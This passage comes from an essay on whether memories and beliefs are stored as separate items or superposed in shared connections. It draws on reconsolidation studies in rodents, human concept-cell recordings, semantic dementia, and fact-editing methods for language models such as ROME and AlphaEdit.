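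Mood can't explain all the animal results. After the combined treatment that Abdou and colleagues used, light on the engram cells failed to make mice freeze, and a mismatch in how the mice felt would probably not have stopped the light from working. Both explanations may be right about different experiments. A treatment that only impairs retrieval works like the filter in front of Network A, so its results can't support separate storage.

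### Adding to what a mouse already knows

*Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Pérez-Montoyo, Caramés and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how mice keep similar memories apart. A Euronews report on the study, *Scientists uncover how the brain adds new information to an existing memory* (October 2026), might seem to strengthen the case that recall rewrites memories.

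The researchers changed the activity of inhibitory neurons in the dentate gyrus, which limit how many other cells can fire at once. Mice explored two objects, and a day later the researchers moved one of them to see whether the mice would notice. When the researchers had reduced inhibition during the first visit, mice noticed a move of 10 centimeters, which they otherwise missed. When the researchers had increased inhibition, mice missed a move of 15 centimeters but noticed one of 20.

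In a computer model, reducing inhibition helped the network tell similar patterns apart, but also made stored patterns easier to disrupt as the network learned others. Pérez-Montoyo and colleagues then had mice learn the positions of objects in four different arenas, with seven mice in each group. On this task, mice with reduced inhibition did much worse than normal mice.

These results do not show that recall rewrites a memory. The treatment made a difference only when the mice received it before they first learned where the objects were. It had no effect when given just after learning or at recall, and the test at recall measured what the mice remembered then, not whether recall had changed the memory.

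The study is more informative about overlap. If learning about several arenas makes each harder to remember, the memories probably share some resources. But the amount of interference depended on inhibition, and normal mice coped better with the four arenas. Their brains may limit interference in a way that Network A cannot.

### Rewriting one memory and sparing another

Even if recall does rewrite memories, it wouldn't follow that brains store them as Network A does. Network A's weights stay fixed after training, so rewriting at recall would be a difference between brains and the network.

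Rewriting doesn't count against separate storage either. Someone can correct one sentence in a word processor and leave the rest alone. *The brain in motion*, a review of how memories change, contrasts its view with the idea of "discrete and fixed neural representations", but a representation can be discrete without being fixed. The review gives good reasons to think that memories keep changing, which leaves open whether one memory can change without the others.

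Doyère and colleagues (2007) taught rats to fear two sounds, then played only one of them while a drug in the amygdala interfered with reconsolidation. The rats lost some of their fear of that sound but not of the other. The amygdala's electrical response to the replayed sound also weakened, which suggests that the treatment had changed particular synapses and not just the rats' ability to retrieve the memory.

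This selectivity is informative because the treatment was crude. The drug reached the synapses for both sounds, and the researchers hadn't tagged any cells. Only recall determined which memory would suffer. The two-connection memory for Clouseau's beliefs shows why this would be surprising if both memories used the same synapses. With weights of 3 and 1, it gave 4 for the hotel (their sum) and 2 for the train (their difference). Suppose that a question about the train makes both connections unstable, and that a drug then halves every unstable weight, leaving 1.5 and 0.5:

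hotel: 1.5 + 0.5 = 2

train: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Recalling the fact about the train has damaged the information about the hotel just as much. So if a drug that weakens every unstable connection damages one memory but spares another, the two memories probably rely on at least partly different synapses.

Debiec and colleagues (2006) tested more closely connected memories. Rats learned that one signal meant a shock, and then that a second signal meant the first, so the second signal should remind a rat of the first. Blocking reconsolidation in the amygdala disrupted a memory that a rat had recalled directly, but not one that it had recalled only through another memory.

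That result casts doubt on one explanation of why two linked memories weakened together in Yokose's mice, namely that the taste reminded the mice of the tone. If indirect reminders don't make a memory vulnerable, the cells the two memories shared may have caused the weakening instead, and the memories may have been harder to separate than they seemed. But Yokose's mice had experienced the taste and tone together over three sessions, so the taste may have become a more direct reminder than the signals Debiec used.

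There is also a little evidence of selectivity in people, including the experiment with two stories by Kroes and colleagues. In *Reactivation of the Unconditioned Stimulus Inhibits the Return of Fear*, Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues (2019) describe their earlier finding that cortisol, a stress hormone, strengthened men's fear of a signal they had just recalled, but not their fear of other signals that had also come with shocks.

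These experiments support separate storage only if the treatments changed what the brain had stored. They also depend on an effect that some laboratories can't reproduce, so a critic of parity can't dismiss the evidence for reconsolidation and then rely on it here. And the memories, like Abdou's two tones, were fairly easy to tell apart.

### Whether it is still the same belief

If recall changes the record of a belief, the person might not have the same belief afterward. Robins (2018), in *Fixed Engrams and Reconsolidation*, points out that memory researchers use two incompatible standards for engrams. Those who study reconsolidation treat an engram as the same one if it involves the same neurons, even if its content changes. Those who think memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex treat it as the same one if its content stays the same, even if the neurons change. Robins argues that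 no experiment could decide between these standards, because the disagreement is about what an engram is.

Commonsense psychology is clearer about beliefs. Suppose Henry remembers that his keys are in the refrigerator, looks there, and finds that someone has moved them to the kitchen table. Even if the same neurons now store the new location, we would say that he has changed his mind. So a belief doesn't stay the same just because the same neurons store it. Its content has to stay the same too.

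Mental files are different, because their content can change. Henry could keep one file on his keys for years while he gains and loses beliefs about where they are.

Suppose that a woman recalls that kangaroos are marsupials, and her brain takes the record apart and rebuilds it with the same content. She still believes it, and her present state depends on the earlier one. As with slower changes in the brain, commonsense psychology doesn't seem to require anything more for a belief to persist.

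Rewriting causes more trouble for memories of events than for beliefs about facts. If the woman reads about a party in her journal while she is recalling it, the rebuilt record may mix what she remembered with what she just read, and the causal theory has to keep remembering and relearning apart. If a teacher repeats that kangaroos are marsupials while she is recalling that fact, her belief may rest on two lessons instead of one, but it is still the same belief.

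A brief period of instability also would not mean that she stopped believing it. Researchers who study reconsolidation often test animals a few hours after recall and again the next day. If a drug has prevented restabilizing, the animals should still remember at the first test and have trouble only at the second. An unstable memory can therefore still guide behavior, just as Clouseau could use his belief about the train while his brain was restabilizing it.

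Rewriting would be a serious threat to belief only if it often changed the content. Suppose that each recall had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a fact and that nothing corrected the mistakes. The chance that the fact would survive 100 recalls would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

People recall their own addresses far more than 100 times and rarely lose them. If each recall rewrote a memory with some chance of error, the facts people use most would be the ones they were most likely to get wrong. So either rewriting is very accurate, or other sources of the same information correct the errors, or recall mostly leaves well-learned facts unchanged. The water-maze experiments fit the last possibility, since anisomycin after recall did not impair memory in rats that had always found the platform in the same place.

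## Whether findings about events and fear extend to beliefs about facts

Most of the experiments that added, erased or reactivated a single memory tested whether a mouse froze in a box or at a tone. That is simpler than a rat's knowledge of where a hidden platform is, which is close to knowledge of a fact. The 1990 argument is about what people believe, and a person's belief that kangaroos are marsupials differs from a mouse's fear in ways that could affect how the brain stores it.

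The mouse learned from one or two bad experiences, but a person may come across the fact about kangaroos many times in lessons, books and zoos. The mouse also shows what it learned through one reaction, while a person can use the fact to answer a question, infer that kangaroos have pouches, or correct someone who thinks they are rodents.

Memories of events and memories of facts may also depend on different parts of the brain. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a child whose teacher points to a map and says that Paris is the capital of France. At first the child can recall the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later only the fact remains. The surgery that removed parts of H.M.'s temporal lobes had a similar effect on some of his older memories. He knew that he had once had a birthday party, but not where it was or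 who came. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll, in *Eliminating episodic memory?*, discuss another patient, K.C., whose hippocampus and other brain areas were damaged in a traffic accident. Afterward he could not recall a single event from his life, but he still knew many of the facts he had learned before the accident. Results about engram cells in a mouse's hippocampus may therefore not apply to the memory of facts that such patients keep.

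The line between memory for events and memory for facts isn't sharp. Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction, thought it pointless to sort individual memories into one kind or the other, because most draw on both. Some theorists doubt that the brain has a separate system for remembering events, partly because K.C. couldn't imagine future events either. Andonovski and colleagues think this doubt goes too far. Even if they are right, a belief like Henry's about his keys could depend on both kinds of memory.

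### Neurons that respond to one person

Most of what researchers know about single neurons in human memory comes from patients with epilepsy. When drugs don't control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes in the brain for about a week to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes can record individual neurons while the patient looks at pictures.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded 993 units in and around the hippocampus of eight patients. (A unit is one neuron, or a few that the researchers couldn't tell apart.) Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to very different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other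 80 pictures the patient saw, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists now call these neurons *concept cells*.

In one patient, a unit responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's activity seems to have depended on what the patient took the building to be and not just on how it looked.

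Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that the brain has one cell for each concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. A session also included only about 90 pictures, so if a neuron responded to just one of all the things a person can recognize, the researchers would almost never have shown that thing.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked out how many things a neuron probably responds to. Let *a* be the fraction of recognizable things that make a neuron respond, and suppose that it responds to *s* of the *S* pictures in a session. If every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, its probability density afterwards is

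f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′

where s′ in the last exponent stands for *s*, so that the exponent is the number of pictures that got no response, and C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For a neuron that responds to 1 picture out of 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1 per cent. Waydo and colleagues extended this method to whole sessions, so that it also took account of neurons that responded to nothing. Over 34 sessions, the average estimate was 0.54 per cent.

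The medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus and its neighbors, contain roughly a billion neurons, and an adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. That gives

neurons per concept: 0.0054 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 5 million

concepts per neuron: 0.0054 × 10,000 to 30,000 ≈ 50 to 150

These figures are rough because they assume that all the neurons help to represent objects and are equally selective. The true fraction could well be lower, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and the researchers chose pictures that patients already knew.

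Concepts that share a neuron are usually related. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, studied 261 units that responded to more than one picture. They measured how closely two things were related by how often web pages mentioned them together, and in some sessions they also asked the patients. One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those relatives. A neuron that responded to one thing had about a 4 per cent chance of responding to a closely related thing, and about a 1 per cent chance of responding to a weakly related one.

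Almost every concept cell helps represent many concepts, but even closely related concepts share few cells. In Network A, by contrast, similar propositions share most of their active input units. Researchers can also usually say what a concept cell responds to, whereas the 1990 argument covers only networks whose hidden units don't represent anything that can be named. If people's knowledge of facts used cells like these throughout, the argument might not apply to it.

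In a 2025 study, Runnan Cao and colleagues proposed that some of these cells respond to visual features that certain faces share, rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the researchers showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for what counted as a response. Shared visual features also couldn't explain why a neuron responds to a written name.

### Why a cell for a person is not a cell for a fact

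Even a neuron that responded only to Jennifer Aniston would not be the belief that she is an actress, because it would be active whether a person believed this, doubted it, or wondered where she lived. Similarly, the patient's unit for the opera house reflected a mistaken belief about a picture, but it was also active when the patient read the words "Sydney Opera", which requires no belief about any picture.

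A belief attributes a property to its subject, and concept cells do not encode such properties. Arruda and Quian Quiroga accept this. They hold that concept cells point to a person without encoding that she is a woman or an actress, and that the cortex stores these details.

A neuron that responds to two things comes a little closer. One neuron responded to Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not to other members of the cast. Another responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, the star of the film *Airplane!*. These neurons link two things without specifying how they are related, so Gallistel's objection to associations applies to them too. The link doesn't distinguish acting in a film about an airplane from owning one. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* found that most neurons that respond to several related things respond in much the same way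 to each. So the activity of such a neuron doesn't show which of them the person is thinking about.

A group of concept cells could form a belief together only if something also showed which concepts went with which. Suppose that Clouseau has groups of cells for the hotel, the train, being closed and being in service. If he believes that the hotel is closed and the train is in service, all four groups might be active. But the same four would be active if he believed that the train line was closed and the hotel's lift was in service.

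The brain might use the timing of neural activity to distinguish "the hotel is bigger than the train" from "the train is bigger than the hotel". In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), patients compared pairs of pictures. Of 61 concept cells, 33 also responded to other pictures when the task required comparing them with the cell's own concept. When two such cells were active, the timing of their activity reflected the order of the pictures. But such a pattern would be present only while the person was thinking about the comparison, so it wouldn't explain how they store the belief while thinking of something else.

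### The same person in two stories

Andonovski's case for separate memories of events relies on an index in the hippocampus, with different neurons for each event. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, which would help to keep memories of similar events separate. It is less clear whether human hippocampal neurons do the same.

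Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught nine patients short stories, usually two about each of two people. In one, the narrator goes to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's shirt. The researchers recorded 737 units, of which 33 responded more to one person (or, in five cases, one place) than to the other. Only one of the 33 distinguished between the two stories about the same person. When patients later retold the stories from memory, none of the 22 units the researchers could still test distinguished between them. Software that used all the recorded units identified the person in a story 84 per cent of the time, but it did no better than chance at identifying which of that person's stories it was.

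This is evidence against an index that uses as many neurons as a concept does. Each unit could have belonged to the index for any of four stories, giving 2,948 chances in total. If each index used 0.54 per cent of neurons, about 16 units should have belonged to an index. If each used only one neuron in 5,000, the researchers would on average have recorded fewer than one such unit, so they could easily have missed indexes that sparse.

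Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found a few neurons that combined information about a picture with information about the question being asked. Sixteen patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then two pictures to compare. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures, and 88 per cent of those were unaffected by the question. The activity of 200 neurons, only a few of them among the 597, depended on the question. One, for example, responded to every picture after "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination, such as a train after "Brighter?", although chance would have produced about three.

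Bausch and colleagues also found signs of how the brain might join a picture to its context. Once the patients had begun the task, neurons for pictures in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before hippocampal neurons for questions. This pattern was absent before the task and continued after it. The task probably strengthened connections between the two groups, although the evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons. If people remember events this way, two memories of a friend would use the same cells for the friend but differ in their links to other cells. An experimenter might still be able to cut one link and leave the other.

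Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, found something more like separate storage. They analyzed recordings from 55 patients who tried to recognize items they had recently seen. A very small share of hippocampal responses were unusually strong, and these occurred more often for old items than for new ones. The effect was clearest for items that had made a neuron more active when the patient first saw them, which resembles the way excitable neurons join engrams in mice. But the overall difference was weak, and within the hippocampus it was statistically significant only when the researchers singled out those items.

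The findings conflict partly because the tasks differ. Recognizing an item from a list doesn't require telling apart two memories of the same person, and a question about brightness is a very different context from a Christmas holiday. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that human memories are as separate as a mouse's memories of two boxes. Human and rodent memory may also differ during sleep. Place cells in sleeping rodents can replay a route in order, whereas *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that human concept cells became active again after a story but not in the story's order.

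### Which knowledge fades first

Concept cells are mostly in brain regions that were missing or damaged in H.M. and K.C., so they can't be the whole basis of the facts these patients still knew. Arruda and Quian Quiroga say that most such knowledge is stored in the cortex, and that the front part of the temporal lobe joins what a person knows about an apple's look, taste and use. Researchers have recorded few single neurons there. The best evidence about how the cortex stores facts comes from what people lose when it is damaged.

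A store of separate items and a superposed store should fail differently. If each fact were a separate item, disease should remove some facts completely and leave others, whether or not they were typical of their kind. If facts share connections, damage should weaken many at once, and facts that are true of many things should last longest. Suppose that lessons about dozens of animals have given "four legs" a strength of 20, while only lessons about zebras have contributed to "stripes", which has a strength of 6. Suppose also that a person can report a feature whose strength is above 4. A disease that halves every strength leaves

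four legs: 10

stripes: 3

The person still knows that a zebra has four legs but has lost the stripes, and now might well call it a horse.

People with *semantic dementia* make mistakes like this. The disease gradually destroys the front of the temporal lobes. Patients still speak fluently and remember recent events fairly well, but they lose the meanings of words and their knowledge of objects. They tend to know that something is an animal long after they have forgotten which animal it is. They usually forget rare features before common ones, so a patient may draw a camel without a hump, or even a duck with four legs.

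The slow fading alone is weak evidence that facts share connections, because it could mean only that each fact is spread out, as with Lashley's rats. The order in which features disappear is better evidence, and the four-legged duck is better still, because the patient has replaced a fact about ducks with one that is true of most other animals. A defender of separate items could reply that the patient lost the item about ducks' legs and guessed. The common facts may also last because people have used them more often. Both are possible, but the idea of a superposed store predicts the whole pattern without these extra assumptions.

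The pattern also suggests that some facts are easier than others to lose on their own. A person can apparently forget that zebras have stripes but remember that they have legs. It would be much stranger to forget that zebras have four legs while remembering that horses, cows and dogs do. The belief that kangaroos are marsupials may be somewhere in between, since being a marsupial sets kangaroos apart from most mammals but not from koalas and wallabies.

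Other brain injuries damage knowledge of one category more than another. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice (1984) described patients who, after a brain infection, could identify man-made objects much better than animals and plants. Other patients have the opposite problem. Neither pattern requires the two categories to be stored separately. Martha Farah and James McClelland (1991) produced both in a network with no division between living and man-made things. Some of its units represented how things look and others what they do. Damage to the visual units impaired knowledge of animals more than knowledge of man-made things, because knowledge of animals relied more on looks.

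Even if the brain stores knowledge of animals and tools separately, losing all knowledge of animals at once is very different from losing a single belief, as Henry did when he forgot where his keys were. Beliefs about animals could all share connections with each other but none with beliefs about tools. If an injury removed knowledge of only one fact, the patient would probably not see a neurologist about it.

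In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with amnesia whose hippocampus had been damaged early in life. They remembered everyday events very poorly but had learned to read, and had learned a good deal of factual knowledge, at ordinary schools. Adults with such damage usually learn new facts slowly, if at all, although H.M. learned a few about people who became famous after his operation. The cortex can therefore store some facts without a healthy hippocampus, and those facts don't need a hippocampal index to keep them separate.

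### Why a new fact may be more separate than an old one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed *complementary learning systems*, a theory of why people have two different ways of learning. It starts from a weakness of networks like Network A. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on one set of sums and then on another, and found that learning the second set quickly destroyed its knowledge of the first. People who learn a second list of words also forget some of the first, but they rarely lose almost all of it.

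A very small network shows why this happens. Let its output be 1 for an animal that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. It has one weight for feathers, which starts at 1, and one for each kind of bird, which starts at 0:

robin: 1 + 0 = 1

penguin: 1 + 0 = 1

The answer for the penguin is wrong. If training corrects it by lowering both of the penguin's weights by 0.5, the results are

penguin: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

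robin: 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

After learning that penguins don't fly, the network no longer gives a clear answer about robins. If training then alternates between the two birds, the weights settle at 2/3 for feathers, 1/3 for robins and −2/3 for penguins, and both answers are right. But a sparrow, which the training left out, gets only 2/3. To add a fact safely, the network must also be trained on the old facts that use the same connections.

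McClelland and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger network that already knew about several birds and fish. When they taught it about penguins alone, it learned quickly but made mistakes about the other animals. Mixing the penguin with the old examples slowed the learning, but the network kept what it knew. This test measured how much one new fact disturbs a trained network, which the 1990 comparison of Networks A and B did not. The amount of disturbance depended on how the researchers taught the fact.

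They proposed that the brain solves the problem by learning twice. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once, using few cells so that the memory overlaps little with others. It then reactivates the memory many times, sometimes during sleep, mixed with reminders of older experiences. Each reactivation changes the cortex slightly, gradually blending the new fact with existing knowledge.

On this account, a fact becomes less separate as it gets older. Just after a teacher says that kangaroos are marsupials, a pupil's memory of it may depend on a small group of hippocampal cells, and damage to those cells could remove it without affecting what she knows about koalas. Ten years later, it may depend on cortical connections that also hold her knowledge of koalas and wallabies. Ramsey and colleagues used Henry's belief about his keys to show that people can lose one belief alone, but that belief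 was probably only hours old when he lost it. The theory predicts that such a recent belief would be separate, while their example of a standing belief would be superposed.

Several findings complicate this. Rey, Bausch and their colleagues found less separation in the human hippocampus than the theory predicts. The cortex can also learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007) found that rats that already knew where several foods were could learn a new food and its location in a single trial, and still remembered it after losing the hippocampus two days later. The cortex may likewise take in new facts within days if they fit what a person already knows. Researchers disagree about whether memories ever stop depending on the hippocampus, but that matters less here because both sides agree that the cortex comes to hold general facts.

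Facts blended in the same weights can still be changed separately. In the small network, the final weights give the right answer for both robins and penguins, and further practice could change either answer alone. This would take many small adjustments to the shared weights, with constant checks on the other birds. A brain that rehearses old knowledge while it learns may be making such adjustments all the time.

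### Corrections that leave something behind

False information often continues to affect people's reasoning after it is corrected. If they stored beliefs as separate items, they should be able to replace the false one. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. They did so less if the correction came with another explanation for the fire.

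Readers may have had two separate items, one about the paint and one about the correction, and sometimes retrieved only the first, much as Clouseau might use his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel. Or the story may have strengthened links between fire, smoke and paint that the correction did not weaken. The effect of offering another explanation suggests a third possibility, that readers kept using the paint because they couldn't explain the smoke without it. That would be a fact about how people reason, and would fit either kind of storage.

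Early ideas about nature can last long after people learn the science that contradicts them. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked college students to judge scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Science and intuition agree about some of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the earth", but disagree about others, such as "the earth revolves around the sun", which doesn't match how the sky looks. Students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed, even though they had learned the science years before. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but doesn't replace them.

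That sounds like two stored beliefs in competition, but one superposed store could produce the same delay. Suppose that science lessons add 5 to the support for each statement, that everyday impressions add or subtract 2, and that people answer faster when the total is larger:

the moon revolves around the earth: 5 + 2 = 7

the earth revolves around the sun: 5 − 2 = 3

The second answer is slower, even though the store produces only one total and nothing in it has to be suppressed. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to find out whether a person can lose the lesson but keep the intuition.

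Alzheimer's disease may come close to providing such a test. Tania Lombrozo, Deborah Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik (2007) found that patients were more likely than healthy people of the same age to accept explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as that it rains so that plants and animals have water to drink. Young children often accept these explanations too. If the patients had once known better and lost that knowledge, the intuition outlasted it, which suggests that the two don't depend on exactly the same connections. But the disease also makes it harder to reconsider a first answer, so a patient who still had the knowledge but didn't use it would respond in the same way.

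## The same tests applied to language models

The parity argument compares brains with networks, so it could be wrong about either. A language model has billions of weights, far more than Network A, and may not store facts in the same way. It is also much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every weight, change some of them, test the model on thousands of questions and then restore the original weights.

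A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in dozens of layers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that each layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and works much like Network A's hidden layer.

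### Looking for a fact's place

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

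Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Much of this effect seemed to come from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a subject and retrieve what the model has learned about it.

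Causal tracing is a little like using light to reactivate tagged cells in a mouse. It shows that some activity is enough to bring back an answer, but not that nearby weights store the fact. So the researchers also tried changing the weights.

### Changing one fact

Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights in one feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the layer's pattern of activity for a subject, and the value carries information about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value that produces the answer "Paris", then changes the weights so that the layer returns that value for the Space Needle's key.

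A simplified version of this works on the two-connection memory for Clouseau's beliefs. If k is the input for one item,

new weights = old weights + (wanted output − current output) × k / (k · k)

where k · k is the sum of the squares of the inputs. For the train, k is (+1, −1), so k · k is 2. The weights are 3 and 1, the current output is 2, and the wanted output is 0. The formula subtracts 1 from the first weight and adds 1 to the second, which gives 2 and 2, the same weights that erased the information about the train before.

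The formula also predicts side effects. The output for any other input x changes by

(wanted output − current output) × (k · x) / (k · k)

where k · x multiplies the two inputs connection by connection and adds the results. For the hotel, whose input is (+1, +1), k · x is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output doesn't change. For an input of (+1, 0), k · x is 1, and the output falls from 3 to 2. Side effects therefore depend on how much the inputs overlap. A layer with thousands of units has much more room for inputs that hardly overlap than Network A had with its four hidden units. ROME also uses statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text to choose a change that disturbs other memories less.

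Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct, such as other places in Seattle. The model favored the correct answer 78.1 per cent of the time before the edits and 75.4 per cent afterward. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the figure fell from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent.

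Simply training one layer on the new statement did far more damage than ROME, lowering the same scores to 40.4 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 10.3 per cent in GPT-J. This crude change made the facts look inseparable, even though ROME mostly kept them apart by changing the same kind of weights more carefully. Two memories in a mouse might likewise look inseparable only because light and drugs are cruder tools than ROME.

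### Editing a fact somewhere else

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked. The editing method ROME was over 96 per cent successful at every layer they tried except the last.

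The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. ROME's high success rate left little for tracing to explain, but that can't be the whole reason for the small increase. With other editing methods and aims, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

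Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the old fact may remain in the weights after a successful edit, much as a mouse may keep a memory that a tone no longer brings back. The edit could then show that a model can gain one answer without much change to its others, but it couldn't show that the model has lost the old fact.

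Recent work treats the two questions separately. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists two standards for a good edit, that it should change only the target fact and that it should involve only a small part of the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that can fill in missing words in any order. It looks for facts by tracing, then measures directly where editing works best. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts in language models as "distributed but partially localizable". This seems fair, although it may apply only to simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses statements that link a subject to one answer, because these are the easiest to test.

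### More and less than one belief

When Henry forgets something, he should lose the beliefs that depended on it and keep the others. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested language models on both requirements.

*ALOE* (2026) describes findings that edits to language models still disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to update facts that the new fact implies. For example, editing a person's birthplace may change the model's answer about that person's employer. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may still place it in the United States.

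The first problem isn't surprising, given how ROME works. Its key stands for the subject, so everything the layer retrieves about the Space Needle depends on the same key. ROME is designed to limit the damage by choosing a value that lets the model complete "Space Needle is a" much as before, but that protects only the most basic facts. The scores for other places in Seattle don't detect this damage, because those places are different subjects. If models store facts by subject, the fact that kangaroos are marsupials may be easier to separate from facts about koalas than from other facts about kangaroos.

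Edits can also be too narrow. Meng and colleagues found that edits work in only one direction, so changing the location a model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle. Chalmers similarly describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome that still doesn't name it when asked about a tower in Rome. He adds that such models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. So what people would call one belief may correspond to several items in a model, each tied to a way of asking.

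Early tests probably made edits look cleaner than they are. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes newer tests that cover implied facts or use more natural questions. Edits that work on the original prompt can do worse when the questions are natural, when the model answers freely, or when researchers make many edits in a row.

The AlphaEdit study reports that as researchers add more edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, the model's answers to unrelated questions drift, and it eventually forgets a great deal. This suggests that each edit does a little damage that tests of a single edit can miss. AlphaEdit is designed to prevent this by allowing only changes that preserve the outputs for a large sample of other facts, but each protected fact can leave fewer possible changes. In the two-connection memory, protecting both the hotel and the train would rule out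 any change.

Facts in language models are partly discrete by the 1990 paper's standard. Researchers can change one and leave most others unchanged, which is more than anyone showed for Network A. But they haven't found a way to change only one belief and the beliefs that depend on it.

### Weights that stay the same

After training ends, a language model can use a fact repeatedly without changing the weights that store it. Its storage is in this respect more stable than a brain's, because in people, recalling a memory may sometimes make it open to change.

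In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) sees this passivity as a reason to be careful with the word "belief". He says a language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He accepts that such a model can encode knowledge but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something "completely passive". A sleeping person isn't using her belief about kangaroos either, but she can wake up and act on it. So Shanahan's objection is about what the model can do, not how it stores facts.

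Fixed weights also don't guarantee consistent answers. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers doubt that language models have stable beliefs because the models' answers can change with the wording of a question. Chalmers thinks a model plausibly believes something when it consistently gives the same answer, even a wrong one. If its answer depends on the prompt, the model may have no single lasting belief on the question, even though its weights stay the same.

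### A table of stored phrases

Designers can also build a model that stores some things separately. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) describes Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University that lets a model look up familiar phrases in a table. An ordinary language model may need several layers to recognize a familiar name. When one model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", its state at the last word represented the country of Wales in the first layers, then a royal title, and Diana only in the sixth layer.

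The module takes the last two or three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula called a *hash* turns them into row numbers in several tables. Each row holds a list of numbers, and the module joins the lists from the selected rows. It then compares the combined list with the model's current state to calculate a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and multiplies the list by it. If the list doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the list has almost no effect.

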